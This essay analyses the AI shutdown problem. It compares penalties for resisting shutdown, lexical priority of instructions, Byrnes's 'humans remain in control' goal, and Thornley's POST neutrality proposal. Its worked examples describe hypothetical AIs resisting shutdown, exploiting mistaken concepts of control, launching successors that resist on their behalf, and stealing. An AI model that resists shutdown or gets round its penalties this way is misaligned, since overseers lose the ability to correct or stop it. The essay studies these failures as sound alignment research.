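Suppose an AI receives ten shutdown requests and can obey or refuse each one. If it obeys all ten, a utility function for obedience predicts every choice with near certainty. A uniform guess gives each choice a probability of 1/2, so the utility function gains one bit per request over guessing, or ten bits in all. If the AI obeys only eight of the ten, the best model predicts obedience with a probability of 0.8, and the total gain is about 2.8 bits. If it obeys half the time at random, the gain is zero.

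A baseline like this doesn't exclude Shah's function. That function predicts any policy that always prescribes one act, so with no limit on U, the twitching robot would get the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues can limit U to a chosen set of functions, or to functions of chosen variables. They prove that a system always scores zero for goals about variables its decisions can't affect, so if someone has disconnected a robot's arms, its movements can't count as evidence that it wants the lamp to be red.

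The choice of variables can determine whether an obedient AI counts as having a goal. Suppose half of the operator's requests are for the lamp to be on and half are for it to be off, and the AI always complies. If U depends only on whether the lamp is lit, it predicts the AI's choices no better than chance. The score is then zero, and an investigator who looked only for preferences about the lamp would conclude that the AI had no goal. If U can also depend on what the operator asked for, the score is one bit per request.

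Another way to exclude arbitrary patterns is to subtract the length of the function from the number of bits it saves in predicting the AI's behavior. A random pattern of obeying and refusing 100 requests takes about 100 bits to write down, so a function that encodes it saves 100 bits but has a net gain of about zero. If "obey every request" takes 20 bits, its net gain is 80. This is better than only requiring that the function fit past behavior, because a short rule also predicts how the AI will respond to the next request. But "refuse every request" would do equally well for an AI that always refuses. We could use this test to conclude that either AI has a goal, but that wouldn't make power-seeking any more likely in general.

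*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), a later study by Tom Everitt and colleagues, used a different baseline. The researchers estimated how well language models could do on a task from their performance on its parts, then compared this estimate with the models' actual performance. Most of the models tested did not make full use of their abilities. This was evidence about how strongly those models pursued an assigned result, but the study was not designed to find constraints.

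Constraints are hard to detect by testing how well they predict an AI's behavior. When MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a small grid world, goal-directedness scores fell as the task became easier, because more of the available acts were compatible with success. A constraint that rules out very little scores low for the same reason. If an AI has 100 possible acts and its goal singles out one of them, knowing the goal improves prediction by about 6.6 bits per choice. If a constraint rules out only one act, such as disabling the off switch, and the AI chooses among the other 99 at random, knowing the constraint improves prediction by only about 0.0145 bits per choice, even though the AI always obeys it.

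## Goals that combine results with conduct

An AI that only obeyed constraints would be of little use. Developers want a system that does its work and shuts down when asked, so they need a goal that covers both results and conduct. Such a goal differs both from an arbitrary pattern, like twitching once a minute, and from a goal purely about final states. Whether an agent with this goal would resist shutdown depends on how we combine the two parts.

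### A penalty for resisting

The simplest way is to add them:

U(h) = R(h) − L × (the number of shutdown requests the AI resists in h).

R(h) is the value of the results in history h, and L is the penalty for each act of resistance. Suppose that resisting a request to shut down succeeds with a probability of 0.9, and that success makes R(h) higher by 10 than shutting down would. If the AI fails, it gains nothing. The expected gain from resisting is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so L must exceed 9 to prevent resistance. If success would add 1,000 instead, L must exceed 900.

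A finite penalty therefore fails to deter resistance once the stakes are high enough. The penalty needed to deter a system rises with its ability, because a more capable system is more likely to succeed in resisting and can also do more with the extra time. A penalty of 5 is enough to deter a system with a 30 percent chance of gaining 10, but it would hardly affect the choice of a system that stands to gain 1,000.

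The penalty can outweigh any result if there is a limit to how much results are worth. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add a bonus to the value of the task when the AI follows the operator's instruction to shut down or stay on. This works if the bonus is larger than the biggest possible difference in value between task outcomes, but that difference grows with the number of tasks. If the outcomes of one task differ by up to 10 points, the bonus must exceed 10 for one task and 3,000 for 300. An infinite bonus would cover any number of tasks, but every obedient act would then score infinity, so the scores wouldn't distinguish good work from bad.

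Benavoli and colleagues solve this by giving the instruction lexical priority. The AI first compares its options by whether they follow the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. They think lexical priority suits shutdown because it is fairly clear what counts as shutting down when told to. They think it suits a rule like "do not kill" less well, since that might forbid driving altogether. That seems right as long as the first comparison covers only the present instruction. If it covered the probability of obeying every future instruction, the AI would again sacrifice anything else for a slightly better chance of compliance.

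They also point out that a system may not learn such a bonus from examples of human preferences. If the examples don't record whether the person wanted the system off, the system learns a general preference for shutdown or for staying on, whichever is more common in the data.

### What a request changes

So far the gain from resisting has been a fixed number, but a shutdown request gives the AI new information. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an urgent request should make an agent more confident that carrying on risks a catastrophe. Suppose the request convinces the AI that staying on has a 5 percent chance of causing harm worth −1,000, and that otherwise it would still gain 10. Staying on is now worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5, so the AI would shut down even without a penalty. This requires the AI's goals to give the harm negative value, since a system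 that cares only about paperclips would update its beliefs about human welfare and carry on.

Thorstad's second point concerns a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024. Under six conditions, an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. One condition is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did when it could influence the button. In the formula above, this amounts to setting L to zero.

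An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would violate this condition once the history includes a request. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but that, when told to drop it, would rather obey. Thornley defends the condition by arguing that it would be hard to train an agent to be reliably averse to tampering with its button. The theorem doesn't show whether such training would be hard, because it applies only to agents without a conduct term.

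### Keeping humans in control

Steven Byrnes, who defended the restaurant customer, wants to combine results with something broader than obeying requests. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes (2021) describes an AI that gives each possible plan one score for how well it fits the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and another for how well it fits "the humans will remain in control". The AI combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both.

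The final state alone doesn't show whether humans remained in control. An AI could take over for ten years and then hand everything back, and the final state might be the same as if people had been in charge throughout. That plan satisfies the goal "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" but not "the humans will remain in control".

Byrnes raises several objections to the proposal. The AI has to learn the two concepts, and they may fail in situations unlike any it has learned from. It might also rewrite itself to drop its concern for human control, or build a successor without that concern. It wouldn't do this deliberately, because the plan would score low on control, but it might do it by accident. An AI that cares only about future paperclips will also make more of them than one that cares about something else as well. Byrnes accepts this disadvantage, but notes that people care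 about both kinds of thing and still invented rocket engines.

A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that earlier formal work on shutdown already used utilities over histories. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, defines utility over an action, an observation and a second action, which together are the complete history in its small model. Work on making agents indifferent to shutdown also defined rewards over histories. Byrnes had assumed that this work used future states, and corrected the post. The correction weakens the suggestion that earlier attempts failed because they looked only at future states. An agent built by the indifference method apparently wouldn't repair a broken off switch, even though its rewards covered histories.

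Another commenter argued that people control an AI if it *would* shut down if they wanted it to, which depends on more than what happens in a history. A function over histories therefore misses control when nobody ever asks for a shutdown. The commenter added that rewarding an AI when the shutdown button press and the shutdown coincide could lead it to manipulate whether people press the button. Byrnes suggested scoring each history from a God's-eye view, including what the AI was trying to do, so that histories with manipulation score badly. The commenter thought this could work in principle but found it awkward, because the AI would be ranking histories that contain its own reasoning about the ranking.

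"The humans will remain in control" can itself be a promotional goal, spread over time. Suppose an operator asks the AI to shut down just as a rival system is about to seize power. If the AI wants humans to remain in control, whoever threatens that control, it has a reason to stay on and fight. A rule that the AI must not take control from people would give it no such reason. Byrnes also mentions "I'm being helpful" as a possible concept, which is closer to a goal about the AI's own conduct.

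### Fooling a concept

One critic objected that if an AI needs a high score from something that recognizes acceptable plans, fooling the recognizer becomes part of making a plan that works. Byrnes replied with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. She judges each plan by her own understanding of it, not with an external recognizer that she could fool. She would turn down a machine that merely made her believe she had saved the forest.

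The reply works against deliberate self-deception, but a search for high scores can still exploit a mistaken concept, as with the AI that counted only typed requests. Suppose an AI considers a million plans that would take control from people and make enormous numbers of paperclips. If its concept of control is slightly wrong and it misclassifies one in 10,000 of them as safe, 100 plans will seem both safe and extremely productive, and the AI will probably choose one of them. Byrnes accepts that this kind of problem is real. Sally and a colleague might disagree about whether moving every tree and animal to another planet counts as saving the rainforest, and either could then do something that horrifies the other. Byrnes suggests that the AI should detect when a plan requires applying its concepts to unfamiliar situations, and either lower the plan's score or ask a person.

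In 2025 a commenter pressed Byrnes to state the proposal mathematically, at least for a toy world, and to specify how the AI should combine the two scores. The commenter also asked whether the system would still be useful if control counted for enough to keep it safe. They suspected that a function that multiplied the scores would give its highest values to things nobody wants, and thought that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, had already tried something similar without success.

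Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to formalize concepts like "going to the football game" either, yet people plan with them. Byrnes wrote the post to rebut the claim that this line of research is doomed, not to offer a finished plan, and had by then become somewhat more skeptical of the approach. The lack of a formula doesn't show that the goal is impossible, but without one we can't do the break-even calculation, so we don't know how large a gain would lead the AI to give up on human control.

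Another worry is that an AI may not pass its limits on conduct to its successors. An AI that wants more human lives has a reason to build successors that want the same, but an AI that only wants not to commit murder itself doesn't obviously have a reason to pass that on, just as someone who can't stand touching insects may be happy to let somebody else pick them up. Similarly, an AI with a penalty of 2,000 for resisting shutdown wouldn't resist for an expected gain of 900. But if it can launch another system that will resist on its behalf, and the penalty doesn't cover launching it, the AI can get the expected gain without the penalty.

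Byrnes thinks an ordinary notion of responsibility might close this gap, since someone who builds a robot to murder a friend is still a bad friend. Hammerton's case of the self-running program that steals money supports this, because setting up the program is already wrong. Another participant argued that an agent that really valued integrity would try to give its successors integrity too. But the rewritten function has to include this explicitly, because a penalty that covers only the AI's own refusals leaves it out.

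### Preferences between histories of the same length

Thornley's own proposal, from 2025, doesn't weigh conduct against results. It tries to remove the preference for staying on. A trajectory here is the sequence of states and actions up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST:

- The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
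- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

"Preference" is defined by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random.

Thornley's example is an AI that cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer trajectory more likely.

| Option | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected total |
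|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. But at either trajectory length, allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip than resisting, so resisting helps only by making the longer trajectory more likely. A POST agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, so it doesn't care which length is more likely, and it allows shutdown.

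The proof first extends POST from trajectories to gambles, using some further conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet. It then adds the principle that an agent won't use resources to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, if a wheel will decide your ice cream flavor and you have no preference between any of the flavors, you won't bribe the seller to favor one. It follows that the agent is neutral, meaning it never uses resources to make one trajectory length more likely than another. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses up some time, energy or computing power that could have gone into making paperclips. The agent doesn't resist when resisting would use up such resources and some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for every length and better for some.

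A POST agent would choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown if resisting were certain to lead to one length and allowing it to another. Thornley argues that a capable agent will hardly ever face such a choice, because it will never be completely certain that an act rules out some length. Both options in the table leave some chance of each length, so the agent can compare them.

### No single utility function

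POST makes an agent's preferences incomplete. Let A be a one-step trajectory with 5 paperclips, and let B and C be two-step trajectories with 4 and 6 paperclips. The agent has no preference between A and B or between A and C, but it prefers C to B. If a utility function represented these preferences, A would have the same utility as both B and C. B and C would then have equal utilities, but the agent prefers C.

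People have preferences like this too. Someone may be undecided between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still undecided when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they definitely prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

Benavoli and colleagues represent incomplete preferences with several utility functions, where the agent prefers one option to another only if the functions don't conflict over which is better. For POST, if no trajectory contains more than 1,000 paperclips, two functions are enough. One is the number of paperclips plus 2,000 points per step, and the other is the number of paperclips minus 2,000 points per step. They rank trajectories of the same length identically and trajectories of different lengths in opposite orders.

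This doesn't work for gambles, though. If a function gave some longer trajectory a higher utility than some shorter one, a small enough sacrifice to make the longer one more likely would raise expected utility. A neutral agent never makes such a sacrifice, whether to make a longer trajectory more likely or a shorter one. So the function would have to give every two-step trajectory the same utility as every one-step trajectory, and all two-step trajectories would therefore have equal utility. Paperclips would then make no difference to utility. The same argument applies to each function in a set, so adding more functions doesn't help.

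This limits the claim that every goal can be rewritten as a utility function. A penalty function can still fit the neutral agent's policy, but no function that ranks trajectories only by their paperclips and length can. Where the agent chooses at random, the penalty function can only permit both options. An agent that always picks the longer trajectory in those cases would therefore fit the function equally well, even though it has the bias that POST was meant to remove.

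Money pumps are also a standard objection to incomplete preferences. An agent with no preference between C and A, or between A and B, might swap C for A and then A for B, even though it prefers C to B. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing to end up with anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past options affect present choices in this way, but for a designer it matters more that an agent can do it.

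Training could hide such gaps in preference. When developers ask people which of two answers is better, they usually don't allow "I can't compare them". Benavoli and colleagues show that someone forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently on different days and so appear irrational. In their model, a system that is certain it knows what this person wants stops deferring to her, because it treats her inconsistent choices as mistakes.

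### What neutrality costs

A neutral agent ignores how its actions affect the chance of shutdown, which can make it reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an AI earns money for its user. Honest work earns $1 now and carries a 1 percent chance of early shutdown, while stealing earns $2 and carries a 99 percent chance. If the AI isn't shut down early, it earns another $100 either way. Working has an expected value of $100 and stealing only $3, but stealing earns $1 more whether or not the AI is shut down early, so the neutral agent steals. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about not stealing. Such retraining adds a conduct term to the agent's goal, so POST doesn't remove the need for one.

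The agent can also have a reason to arrange in advance to resist shutdown. Suppose it has $2 and is waiting for a coin toss. After heads, it will stay on but earn nothing more. After tails, it will probably be shut down early, but would earn another $3 if it stayed on. Building a robot that will resist shutdown after tails makes the profitable case a larger share of the long trajectories, which raises their average from $2.50 to about $3.33. The short trajectories are still worth $2, so a neutral agent builds the robot if it is free. If the robot costs $1, both averages are lower than they would be without it, so the agent doesn't build it. Thornley expects such commitments to be costly in practice, but this depends on what the agent can build and how cheaply.

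Thorstad objects that neutrality, as a safety measure, sacrifices a lot of performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button makes the game longer, and gave them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. The agents learned to spread their choices almost evenly over the lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for each length. But if a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 101, an ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 101, while an agent that splits its choices evenly averages 51. This loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the long game increases.

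Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes, but who overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley answers a similar comparison by saying that such a person makes a mistake by his own standards, since he would rather pay and stay free. The POST agent doesn't prefer a longer trajectory with more coins, so it isn't irrational, but its user may well have wanted the extra coins.

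Even if the training works perfectly, POST removes only one of the means on Bostrom's list. A neutral agent that wants paperclips still has reason to acquire money, computing power and better technology, because these would help it make more paperclips before shutdown, almost regardless of when shutdown happens. It also has reason to protect itself from everything except shutdown. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so a trash-collecting robot wrecked by a car hasn't been shut down, and a neutral robot will wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing the road.
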